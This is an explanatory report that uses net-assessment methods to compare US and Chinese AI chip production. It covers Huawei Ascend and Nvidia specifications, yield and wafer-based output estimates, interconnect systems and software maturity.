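# Comparing US and Chinese AI chip production and electricity supply: methods, estimates and policy uses

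## What a net assessment is and what this one compares

A net assessment is a side-by-side study of two competitors. Analysts look for lasting differences and long-running trends, and try to describe how the competition stands before anyone proposes what to do about it. The US government developed the method during the Cold War to compare the United States with the Soviet Union. Analysts now ask similar questions about the United States and China in artificial intelligence, particularly about the hardware it runs on.

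That hardware consists mainly of AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. *Compute* means the total capacity of a set of chips to carry out AI calculations. A country's compute depends on how many AI chips it can make or buy, how good those chips are, and whether it has the electricity to run them. US export controls limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and the machines that make them, and arguments about those controls rely heavily on estimates of these quantities.

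### Marshall's method

Andrew Marshall, the person most responsible for net assessment, trained as an economist and spent two decades at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US military. As Skypek (2010) recounts in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, Marshall argued in 1966 that analysts can estimate a country's military power only relative to that of another country or alliance. He also warned against only counting forces and equipment. In 1940 Germany overran French and British forces that were roughly equal to its own in numbers and equipment, because it had found a better way to use its forces.

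In November 1971 President Nixon, dissatisfied with the intelligence agencies' reporting on Soviet forces, set up a Net Assessment Group in the National Security Council, led by Marshall. In 1973 memos that people still cite, Marshall described a net assessment as "a careful comparison of U.S. weapon systems, forces, and policies" with those of other countries. The comparison also covers training, logistics and how procurement habits affect cost and delay. It produces a "diagnosis of problems and opportunities, rather than recommended actions". Marshall thought senior officials mostly needed to know whether the United States had a problem, how big it was, whether it was getting worse or better, and what caused it.

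The best short source on the working habits behind those memos is *Net Assessment* (Bracken, 2006), a guide for military officers. It explains "net" by analogy with net profit. Just as an accountant subtracts costs from revenue, a net assessor sets one side's actions against the other's to get a single picture. Large governments divide this work. Intelligence agencies study the adversary, the armed forces plan for themselves, and both can easily assume that someone more senior is combining the two.

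Bracken also asks analysts to choose their time span deliberately. In 2006 more than 800 Chinese missiles faced Taiwan, compared with almost none twenty years earlier, although the change in any single year had been small. Analysts also look for asymmetries, the ways in which competitors differ in kind. In the 1970s General Motors watched Ford and Chrysler, which bought the same steel and hired from the same labour markets, and missed Toyota and Nissan, which ran their factories differently. Finally, analysts extend the trends into scenarios. Skypek describes scenarios that reach twenty to twenty-five years ahead, which the office tested in war games with a Red team, a Blue team and a neutral Control team. Nobody attempts to forecast AI chips that far ahead, and a forecast to 2030 is already considered long.

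An intelligence estimate covers only the adversary, whereas a net assessment also takes US forces, programmes and policies as inputs. Marshall made this distinction in a May 1973 memo to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. For chips, an intelligence estimate might give the number of processors that the Chinese company Huawei will make in a year. A net assessor would compare that number with the output of the US company Nvidia, for the same year and in the same unit, and ask which way the ratio is moving.

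Systems analysis, the quantitative method that the Pentagon relied on under Robert McNamara in the 1960s, differs from net assessment because it looks for the best allocation of resources to a task, and so needs a task with a clear structure. Marshall considered its results incomplete because they reduced complicated problems to numbers. Bracken's more specific objection is that studies seeking an optimum tend to leave out bureaucracies. For example, Soviet weapons design bureaus with political influence received more than their share of the money, and analysts who read careful strategic intent into the resulting weapons misjudged Soviet strategy. Bracken prefers a simple model and a lot of thought about its weak points. Most estimates of AI chip supply have simple models at their core. The analyst multiplies a handful of quantities, and the main difficulty is knowing any of them well.

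Nobody has clearly defined the method, which is a weakness. Skypek found no textbooks on it, and practitioners learned it more by apprenticeship than by study. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected in 1973 that the concept was ill-defined and that civilians should not be assessing military matters. According to Foreign Affairs' *Measures of Power* (2019), many people defined net assessment as "what Andy Marshall does". A finished assessment therefore cannot be checked against a standard procedure, so readers have to check its inputs, including the date, unit and denominator of each figure.

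### The Pentagon's office and its closure

Marshall moved to the Pentagon in late 1973 to direct its new Office of Net Assessment, and stayed until January 2015. The office was always small. The think tank CNAS (2025) said it had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, and credited it with foreseeing China's military challenge several decades ahead.

On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth abolished the office and ordered managers to reassign its staff. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025), he also told the deputy secretary to produce a plan within 30 days for rebuilding the office to match his priorities. Hegseth restored it in October 2025, with lower standing and a smaller budget. However, *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), from the Historical Office of the Secretary of War, still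 lists the director's position as disestablished as of June 2026 and names nobody after James Baker, who left on the day of the closure order. This is consistent with the restoration if the office came back without its old director's post.

### A Cold War precedent: bombers that could not arrive

In the 1950s, RAND analysts tried to estimate how hard the Soviet Union could strike the United States with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had built two types of long-range bomber, known in the West as the Bison and the Bear. Both had serious engine trouble, and Bracken writes that few could have reached the United States without engine failure over the Arctic. A very small group in the intelligence community knew this, but secrecy rules kept them from telling RAND.

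RAND's studies therefore overstated Soviet striking power, though Bracken does not estimate by how much. Their readers in the Pentagon had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. The analysts had treated an input, the number of bombers, as a measure of capability. Even an accurate count could not show how many bombers would reach their targets, because that depended on engine reliability, for which the analysts had no figure.

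It is easy to repeat the mistake with AI hardware. A silicon wafer may yield few usable chips. A finished chip may wait for memory or for a building with enough power, and once running it may perform far below its specification. An analyst needs a conversion rate for each of these steps, and leaving one out amounts to assuming that nothing is lost there. Analysts can also underestimate capacity, because large numbers of weak chips, if well connected, can do work that nobody would expect from the specification of a single chip.

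### The parts of an AI chip

Engineers use "chip" for both a single piece of silicon and the finished device. Here, an *AI chip* is the finished, packaged processor, and a *die* is a single piece of silicon. The research group Epoch AI describes the parts of an AI chip in a 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. The *logic die* does the arithmetic. *High-bandwidth memory* (HBM), a vertical stack of memory dies beside the logic die, supplies it with data. Both rest on an *interposer*, usually a thin slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, which carries thousands of short connections between them. *Packaging* is the work of joining these parts into one device.

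Manufacturers cannot make a single logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power in one package put several dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. A factory with plenty of logic dies still cannot finish these chips without enough HBM and packaging capacity. Analysts call the input in shortest supply the *binding constraint*, because it alone determines how many chips can be made.

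A *process node* is a generation of chip manufacturing. Its name is a length in nanometres, though today that length is more a label than a measurement of anything on the die. A newer node packs transistors more densely, so a die of the same size can do more. Factories make dies on *wafers*, thin discs of silicon typically 300 millimetres across. The usual measure of a factory's capacity is *wafer starts per month*, the number of wafers it begins to process each month. *Yield* is the share of dies, or of finished packages, that work.

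Yield falls quickly as dies get bigger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, with defects scattered at random, the yield is Y = e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. At an illustrative defect density of 0.2 per square centimetre, about 26 percent of the larger dies and 45 percent of the smaller ones would work, so a wafer of the smaller dies would contain about 70 percent more working silicon. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the change, since Huawei now depends more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and less on dies from TSMC in Taiwan.

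A packaging failure can also waste several good logic dies and all the memory around them, so an estimate that starts from wafers needs a package yield as well as a die yield.

### Two units for counting compute

Chips differ too much for a plain count to mean anything. US export rules use a measure called *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip handles. For Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022, the sum is:

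989 trillion operations per second × 16 bits ≈ 15,800

The figure of 989 is for dense 16-bit arithmetic, so it excludes any speedup from skipping zeros in the data. Multiplying by bit length makes scores comparable across number formats. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second when each number is half as long, so without the multiplication a manufacturer could double the score by quoting a shorter format.

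An *H100-equivalent* is an amount of compute equal to the peak arithmetic performance of one H100. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's TPP by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. The Ascend 950 reaches 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, so a million of them are about half a million H100-equivalents. Some analysts instead use B300-equivalents, which are based on a newer and faster Nvidia chip, so the same compute is a much smaller number in that unit.

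Both units measure rated peak arithmetic performance. Epoch AI says they omit other factors, including memory, software, the type of work and the number of chips that can act together as one fast system. For example, Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions that have the same logic dies and therefore the same TPP, but one moves 1.6 terabytes of data per second between memory and logic, and the other moves 4. The slower version is far less useful for the stage of running a model in which the chip must repeatedly read the model's contents from memory, and a total in H100-equivalents does not show this difference. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to fall further short of their rated performance than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's software is less mature.

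### Flow and stock, capacity and generation

*Compute flow* is the compute a country or company produces or acquires in a year, and *compute stock* is the compute it has installed and working on a given date. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026 (the median estimate). These two flows add up to 2.3 million chips, but that total is not China's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026. Some of the new chips will still be in warehouses then, and the stock also includes older and imported chips.

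A flow can also overstate what a producer can sustain if it is drawing down stockpiles. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of foreign logic wafers and HBM in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI models the stockpile as exhausted by the end of 2026. Part of Huawei's output in those two years is therefore weak evidence of how many chips it could make in 2027.

Electricity statistics can mislead in a similar way. *Generating capacity* is the most power a country's plants can deliver at one moment, in gigawatts. *Generation* is the energy they deliver over a year, in terawatt-hours. One gigawatt of capacity running continuously for a year (8,760 hours) produces 8.76 terawatt-hours, while a one-gigawatt solar farm that averages a fifth of its peak output produces about 1.75. A country that builds mostly solar and wind can therefore add capacity much faster than generation, and a comparison of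 capacity alone will favour it. Timing also matters, because data centres draw power at night and in still weather, and annual totals don't show how much is available then.

### Which country does a chip belong to?

Analysts can assign a chip to a country by its designer's nationality, where it was fabricated or where it is installed. These methods give different results for many of the most important chips. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Huawei-designed Ascend 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Nvidia is an American designer, but it also relies on TSMC to make its logic dies.

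| AI chip | By designer | By fabrication of the logic die | By installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chip, die from Taiwan, in a US data centre | United States | Taiwan | United States |
| Nvidia chip, die from Taiwan, in a Chinese data centre | United States | Taiwan | China |
| Ascend 910C, die from TSMC, in a Chinese data centre | China | Taiwan | China |
| Ascend 950, die from SMIC, in a Chinese data centre | China | China | China |

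Counting chips by designer suits questions about companies, such as whether Huawei is catching up with Nvidia. It is a poor guide to what China could make if foreign supplies stopped. Answering that requires a count of *indigenous production*, meaning chips that Chinese firms design and that factories inside China fabricate. This definition leaves open whether the memory must also be Chinese. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, of which about 510,000 depend on foreign HBM from stockpiles or smuggling. If the memory must be Chinese, the count falls to at most 990,000. Even the full 1.5 million would provide less than 4 percent of the compute of Nvidia's output for the year, by Epoch AI's estimate. But a forecast of Chinese output after the stockpile runs out could be badly wrong if it started from the larger count.

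Applying the same strict rule to the United States means counting chips by place of fabrication, so an Nvidia chip with a die from Taiwan counts as Taiwanese. The American lead then shrinks, because only the output of factories on US soil counts. This count poorly reflects who can train large models today, but it gives a fair idea of how exposed the United States would be if it lost access to Taiwan.

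Counting chips by where they are installed comes closest to measuring the compute that a country can use now. It counts Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres as China's, however they got there. It misses remote use, because when a Chinese company rents time on chips in another country, it assigns that compute to the other country. Installation is still the right basis for any comparison with electricity supply, because a power station can only run chips on its own grid.

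## Chip quality: specifications and measured performance

Most comparisons of US and Chinese chip quality rely on specifications, the peak figures that chip designers advertise. They usually compare Nvidia with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

The main specification is arithmetic speed, measured in petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) at a stated precision, which is the number of bits used for each number. AI models work well with low-precision numbers, so newer chips offer 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic as well as the older 16-bit kind. Memory size limits how much of a model a chip can hold, and memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can read data from that memory.

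| Chip | Peak arithmetic, petaflops | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Process node | Shipping date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 (16-bit), 1.98 (8-bit) | 80 | 3.35 | TSMC 5 nm-class | 2022 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4.5 (8-bit), 13.5 (4-bit) | 288 | 8 | TSMC 5 nm-class | 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 (4-bit) | 288 | 22 | TSMC N3P (3 nm-class) | Second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia Feynman | Not published | Not published | Not published | TSMC A16 (1.6 nm-class) | 2028 |
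| Ascend 910C | 0.78 (16-bit) | 128 | 3.2 | 7 nm-class, many dies from TSMC | 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1 (8-bit), 2 (4-bit) | 128 | 1.6 | SMIC N+3 | Early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 (8-bit), 2 (4-bit) | 144 | 4 | SMIC N+3 | Late 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT | 2 (8-bit), 4 (4-bit) | 288 | 9.6 | SMIC N+3 | Early 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | 4 (8-bit), 8 (4-bit) | Not final | 14.4 | Probably SMIC N+4 | 2028 |
| Ascend 980 | 8 (8-bit), 16 (4-bit) | Not published | Not published | Not published | 2029 |

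The Huawei rows start from the roadmap in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), which the company's Eric Xu presented in September of that year, and include the changes Huawei announced a year later. The 960DT's memory figures come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and the process nodes mostly from Epoch AI. Some of the arithmetic performance figures are inferences. The 910C figure is the 300 petaflops that Xu gave for a 384-chip system, divided by 384. The Rubin figure follows from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia's lead over the Ascend 950 will reach 17.5 times in 2027, and the 980 figure assumes that Huawei doubles arithmetic performance again, as it plans to.

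### How the gap changes with the measure

The B300 reaches 13.5 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic and the Ascend 950 reaches 2, a ratio of 6.75. The ratio is 4.5 at 8 bits, because moving from 8 bits to 4 triples the B300's speed but only doubles the Ascend's. The disadvantage for a lab that works in 8-bit numbers is therefore smaller than the usual headline figure of "about seven times".

The B300 has only twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. Bandwidth matters most in *decode*, when a model writes its answer piece by piece. *Prefill*, when the model processes the user's prompt, needs more arithmetic for each byte read. Huawei designed the 950DT for decode and training, and the 950PR for prefill. The B300 has 5 times the bandwidth of the 950PR, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR is closer to Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a less powerful card with the same 2 petaflops of compute and 1.6 terabytes per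 second of bandwidth.

The gap in arithmetic is smaller per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI puts the B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes about $20,000 for the 950DT, for which it found no authoritative price. At those prices, the B300 delivers about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT and the same bandwidth per dollar. These ratios depend on the 950DT's price, which Huawei recently raised by 60 percent because of tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If Epoch AI's $20,000 was the price before the increase, the new price is $32,000. With Nvidia's price unchanged, the B300 would then deliver about 5.4 times as much arithmetic and 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar.

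Estimates of Nvidia's lead also depend on which Huawei chip is used for comparison. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire put Nvidia's lead in total processing performance (TPP) at about 5 times, taking the 910C as Huawei's best chip. The 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, while its successor, the 950, has only 8,000. McGuire took the drop as a possible sign that Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips inside China. However, the 950DT reads its memory a quarter faster than the 910C. It also natively supports 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C does not, so it may well be faster for 8-bit work.

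### From a ratio to years of lag

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. It compares each Huawei chip's release date with that of the closest Nvidia chip. The 950DT, due in late 2026, has memory bandwidth comparable to that of the H100, which began shipping in 2022, but about half its 8-bit arithmetic performance. That suggests a lag of four years, or somewhat more if measured by arithmetic. Epoch AI expects the 970, in late 2028, to be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024. That is also a four-year lag.

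Another method is to ask how long Nvidia took to improve by the size of the gap. If Nvidia's performance doubles every *T* years and its lead is a factor *R*, the lag is *T* × log₂(*R*). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured the doubling times for chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025. Peak 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, and memory size and bandwidth every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Applied to the B300 and the 950DT, these rates give:

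| Measure | Nvidia's lead | Doubling time, years | Lag, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | 6.75 times | 1.43 | 3.9 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 4.5 times | 1.43 | 3.1 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 times | 3.3 to 3.4 | 3.3 to 3.4 |

The results fall within Epoch AI's range. They also show that Huawei would need about as long to close its twofold gap in memory bandwidth as it would to close a fivefold gap in arithmetic performance, because memory improves slowly for all chipmakers.

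The doubling time for arithmetic is the weak point, because it comes from 16-bit performance but is applied here to 8-bit and 4-bit gaps. Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that estimates that mix precisions exaggerate progress, because a designer can get a large one-off gain by moving to a lower-precision format. If 4-bit performance doubled every year, the lag in the top row would be 2.8 years. The calculation also uses Nvidia's past pace, which depended on manufacturing processes that Huawei cannot buy, so it does not forecast how long Huawei would need to catch up.

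On 17 September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said the 960DT would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Huawei had previously planned to launch the whole 960 series in the fourth quarter. The earlier launch affects two widely used forecasts. Epoch AI's forecast of a 17.5-fold gap in 2027 compares Rubin with the 950. McGuire, who expected a 17-fold gap by the second half of 2027, assumed that the 960 would appear only at the end of that year and become widely available in 2028. If the 960DT arrives on time, its 4 petaflops would reduce Rubin's lead to 8.75 times. The gap would still widen from its 2026 level, but by much less than either forecast.

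A launch date does not guarantee large shipments, though. Peddie (2026) cautions in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, an analyst's note on the announcement, that some of the numbers still need a datasheet to confirm them. Huawei kept the launch dates for the 970 and 980 at 2028 and 2029, so the new schedule improves its position in 2027 but leaves the estimated lag for 2028 roughly unchanged.

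### Why Nvidia's chips are faster

A factor of about two in the gap comes from the amount of silicon. The B300 has two logic dies, each close to the maximum manufacturable size, with a total area of about 1,700 square millimetres, while the Ascend 950 has about 800. The remaining factor of roughly three comes from transistor density and from design choices such as clock speed, power budget and the layout of the arithmetic units. Huawei also used some of the 950's limited area for circuits that make the chip easier to program.

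Transistor density will matter more with the next generation. TSMC's N3P, the process used for Rubin, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 113 million for N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, out of China, so SMIC has to build up fine patterns through repeated steps on older machines. This is slower, costlier and more prone to error. Epoch AI expects both manufacturers to improve, with TSMC's density staying about twice SMIC's through 2030.

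Huawei plans to quadruple its chips' arithmetic throughput between the 950 and the 970. The 970 will probably move to SMIC's N+4 process, which would raise transistor density by only 20 percent. Epoch AI expects most of the remaining increase, a factor of more than three, to come from larger dies, more dies in each package, or both. Larger dies tend to lower die yield, and putting more dies in a package tends to lower package yield.

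Nvidia is also enlarging its packages. TSMC measures package size in reticles, and one reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. Its roadmap goes from 5.5 reticles in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028. So if Huawei carries out its packaging plan perfectly, it will mostly keep pace with Nvidia, whose packages use denser silicon.

### LogicFolding

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack logic circuits vertically. Its LogicFolding technique splits a circuit across two or more layers of silicon and bonds them together. This fits more transistors into each square millimetre of chip area without shrinking them, and lets some signals travel through short vertical connections instead of long wires across the die. By 2031, Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by stacking dies made on a 5 nm-class process. Epoch AI expects the result to still be worse than a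 true 1.4 nm chip in power efficiency, yield and cost.

Stacking could also increase memory bandwidth. A conventional chip exchanges data with its memory through the edges of the logic die. Doubling the die's length and width quadruples its area and potential arithmetic but only doubles the total length of its edges, so the supply of data doesn't keep up with the arithmetic units. Memory bonded directly on top of the logic could connect across the whole surface. Stacking more logic without connecting memory this way would worsen the data shortage.

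Huawei is using LogicFolding in phone chips first. It reports that its 2026 Kirin chip, which has two partly folded layers, has 54 percent higher density, 41 percent lower power and a 13 percent higher peak clock speed. The first Ascend with LogicFolding is due in 2030. Nvidia will reportedly stack logic two years earlier, in Feynman, on a process that is already about twice as dense as Huawei's. Epoch AI calculates that two layers on that process would hold over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of chip, compared with 137 million for an unfolded Ascend on N+4.

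Phone chips are easier to make than large AI chips because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. If 70 percent of Kirin dies, at 137 square millimetres each, work, then only about 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. Two randomly paired Kirin dies would both work about half the time, compared with about 12 percent of the time for two dies the size of the 950's, about 400 square millimetres each, and only about 1 percent for two 800-square-millimetre dies.

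Those figures apply when a factory bonds whole wafers together and has to accept whatever pairs of dies result. Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones avoids most of that loss. US export controls do not cover the machines that do this, but Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mainly on whole-wafer bonding. Heat is a problem with both methods, because an AI chip produces far more heat than a phone chip and the upper layer traps it.

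### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei offsets weak chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for the fourth quarter of 2026, is to join up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. Nvidia's standard system, the NVL72, has 72 chips in one rack.

Xu used these totals to claim that the Atlas 950 would be the most powerful system of its kind for several years. He said it would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's Rubin system and 6.7 times the computing power. At the time, Nvidia counted the two dies in each package as separate processors. If each package counts as one processor, as in Huawei's count of its own chips, the Atlas 950 has 8,192 and the Rubin system has 72, a ratio of about 114. By Huawei's figures, then, a Rubin package is about 17 times as powerful as a 950 chip, which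 is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

The two systems also connect their chips differently. The NVL72 uses a *non-blocking* network, in which all 72 chips can send data at the same time, each at its full 900 gigabytes per second, regardless of destination. Huawei achieved this for 384 chips, at about 400 gigabytes per second each, but cannot do it for 8,192. The Atlas 950 design instead puts 64 chips in a rack and 16 racks in a group of 1,024, then joins eight groups through a further layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have fast, direct links, but data for a distant chip makes several hops through equipment that many other chips share, and congestion there can delay it.

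Huawei's advertised bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second probably counts both directions, which would mean 1 terabyte per second each way. This is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and data may cross the network more slowly. The *bisection bandwidth*, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other half, would help engineers judge this, but Huawei has not published it.

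Nvidia's systems also slow down with distance, as data leaving an NVL72 rack moves at about 100 gigabytes per second per chip, a ninth of the rate inside. Jobs that need more than 72 chips must use these slower links on Nvidia hardware, so they could benefit from Huawei's larger domain. The best candidates are *mixture-of-experts* models, which consist of many sub-networks and send each piece of text to only a few of them. Spreading the sub-networks over more chips gives the model more memory, and the messages between chips are small. Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted in The Straits Times, argues that networking, packaging and joint design of hardware and software are narrowing the effective gap. Epoch AI agrees that large systems are Huawei's strongest area, but finds too little evidence from production use to assume that they make up for its weaker chips.

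Huawei's latest plans are also for smaller systems. In 2025 Xu announced an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips and 30 exaflops (30,000 petaflops) of 8-bit arithmetic. The 960 system that Huawei presented in September 2026 has 4,096 chips and at most 8 exaflops, according to *2026华为全联接大会* (杨, 2026). That maximum equals the planned performance of the Atlas 950, which has twice as many chips. Huawei may have found the larger network impractical, or may lack the chips to fill it. It may still intend to build the larger version.

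The Atlas 950 that Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026). That is one group in the full design, so this system would not have tested the top layer of switches, where congestion is most likely.

Reports also conflict about which chips Huawei's installed systems use. 董 says that more than 1,000 deployed systems use the Ascend 950, while TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) describes them as 910C systems. TechNode's version is more plausible, because a thousand 950 systems the size of the July machine would need about a million chips, roughly three times the number of 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei's practical experience is therefore mostly with systems of 384 chips or fewer.

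### Measured performance

A chip's specifications give its maximum performance, and there is little public evidence of how close Ascend chips come to theirs. The most cited test comes from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab. According to McGuire, its researchers found that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. The 910C's rated arithmetic speed is about 80 percent of the H100's, so it reached about three-quarters as large a share of its rated speed as the H100 did.

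If the 950 fell short to the same degree, the B300 would be about 9 times as fast at 4-bit precision in practice, up from 6.75 times. But the 950 is a different design, and a single percentage reported without a workload is a poor basis for extrapolation. McGuire also identifies the comparison chip as the H100 in one place and the H200 in another. The H200 has faster memory, so the difference matters for any task that depends on memory bandwidth.

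Software can make a larger difference than this. Epoch AI cites a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which the same Nvidia system ran under two programs for serving AI models. Each chip produced 1,920 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second under one program and 9,228 under the other. A benchmark that runs an Ascend chip on poorly tuned software could therefore understate the hardware's performance by a factor of several, and a comparison with a poorly tuned Nvidia system could overstate Ascend's relative performance by just as much.

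Huawei's forecasts imply that each chip in the full Atlas 950 would do about a fifth less training work than a 910C. Xu said the system would train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system before it, but it has 21 times as many chips. The 950's lower TPP and the losses in a larger network could both contribute, and the forecast does not separate them. For *inference*, or running a finished model, Xu forecast a gain of 26.5 times, which is about a quarter more per chip, with help from 4-bit arithmetic.

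As more chips work on one job, each spends more of its time waiting for data. Engineers track this loss with *model FLOPs utilisation*, the share of a system's peak arithmetic that goes into useful work on the model. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that its new interconnect raises this share from 20 to 35 percent in clusters of 100,000 chips. If so, the same chips would do 75 percent more work with no change in their specifications. Because this is a vendor's claim, and utilisation varies a great deal with the model and the numerical precision, it needs a test on a named model before it is used in an estimate.

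Specifications also omit reliability. McGuire describes Ascend chips as substantially less reliable than Nvidia's, which is a problem in training because one failed chip can interrupt thousands of others.

Xu called the memory in Huawei's 950PR a low-cost form of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type. Epoch AI cites the memory's low bandwidth and a purported photograph that shows it too far from the logic dies to be HBM. An analyst who took Huawei's label literally would overestimate how much HBM China can make.

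### Software and training on Ascend

Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, is one of its main advantages. AI developers have used it for years, and their demanding projects expose faults and bottlenecks that Nvidia fixes. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

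Huawei has had more success with its own models. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 8,192 Ascend chips. Large training runs on Ascend are possible, at least when the chips' designer also runs the project. DeepSeek's experience suggests that a capable outside lab found it much harder with the chips and software available at the time. Both cases came before the Ascend 950, so they are weak evidence about training on the current chips.

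Huawei is trying to make the platform easier for outsiders to use. Xu promised to open most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025. The 950 can also run code written in the programming style on which CUDA is built, which earlier Ascend chips could not. In September 2026 Wang said that Ascend's software community had 5,270 active developers a month. According to Li, 61 percent of them (about 3,200) work outside Huawei, and this was the first time that outsiders were the majority. Huawei called this a turning point. The community is small for a platform meant to replace CUDA, although a few strong teams at large AI labs may matter more than the total.

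CANN may improve quickly, because Chinese labs are short of compute and have good reason to get more performance out of Ascend chips. They also publish more of their work than the leading American labs, so Huawei can learn from them and adjust its next designs. Epoch AI finds this argument plausible but sees the improvement only in its early stages, noting that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

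The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. But DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still do most of their training on Nvidia chips.

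## Production volume: estimates built from wafers, yields and memory

Analysts have no reliable count of the AI chips Huawei makes, so most estimates are based on how many chips the available silicon and memory could support. Widely quoted estimates put Huawei's compute output at 1 to 5 percent of its American competitors'. Some of these use this method, while others start from an assumed number of chips.

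### From wafers to finished chips

The calculation for logic starts with the number of wafers that a factory devotes to a chip. Multiplying by the dies that fit on a wafer, and then by the die yield, gives the number of working dies. Dividing that by the logic dies in each chip gives the number of chips they could supply. For memory, the analyst divides the available HBM stacks by the number each chip needs. The smaller of the two results limits how many packages a factory can assemble, and some of those packages will fail:

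finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Packaging capacity could be a third limit. Epoch AI assumes that memory will limit production through 2028, and notes that its figures are upper bounds if packaging or logic runs out first.

A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, but rectangular dies leave some of the area near its edge unused. A standard approximation gives about 80 dies per wafer for the Ascend 910C, whose dies are 665 square millimetres each, and about 143 for the Ascend 950, whose dies are 400 square millimetres each.

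Yield widens this difference. In Epoch AI's phone-chip example, yield falls from 70 percent for a die of 137 square millimetres to 12 percent for one of 800. The 70 percent figure implies a defect density of −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37, or 0.26 per square centimetre. At that density, the yield would be about 18 percent for the 910C's dies and 35 percent for the 950's. One wafer would supply about 14 working 910C dies, enough for 7 chips, or about 50 working 950 dies, enough for 25 chips.

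SMIC's actual yields are uncertain. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, cites two reports that put Ascend yields between 5 and 20 percent, and assumes yields of 60 to 80 percent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A yield of 18 percent for the 910C would be near the top of that Ascend range.

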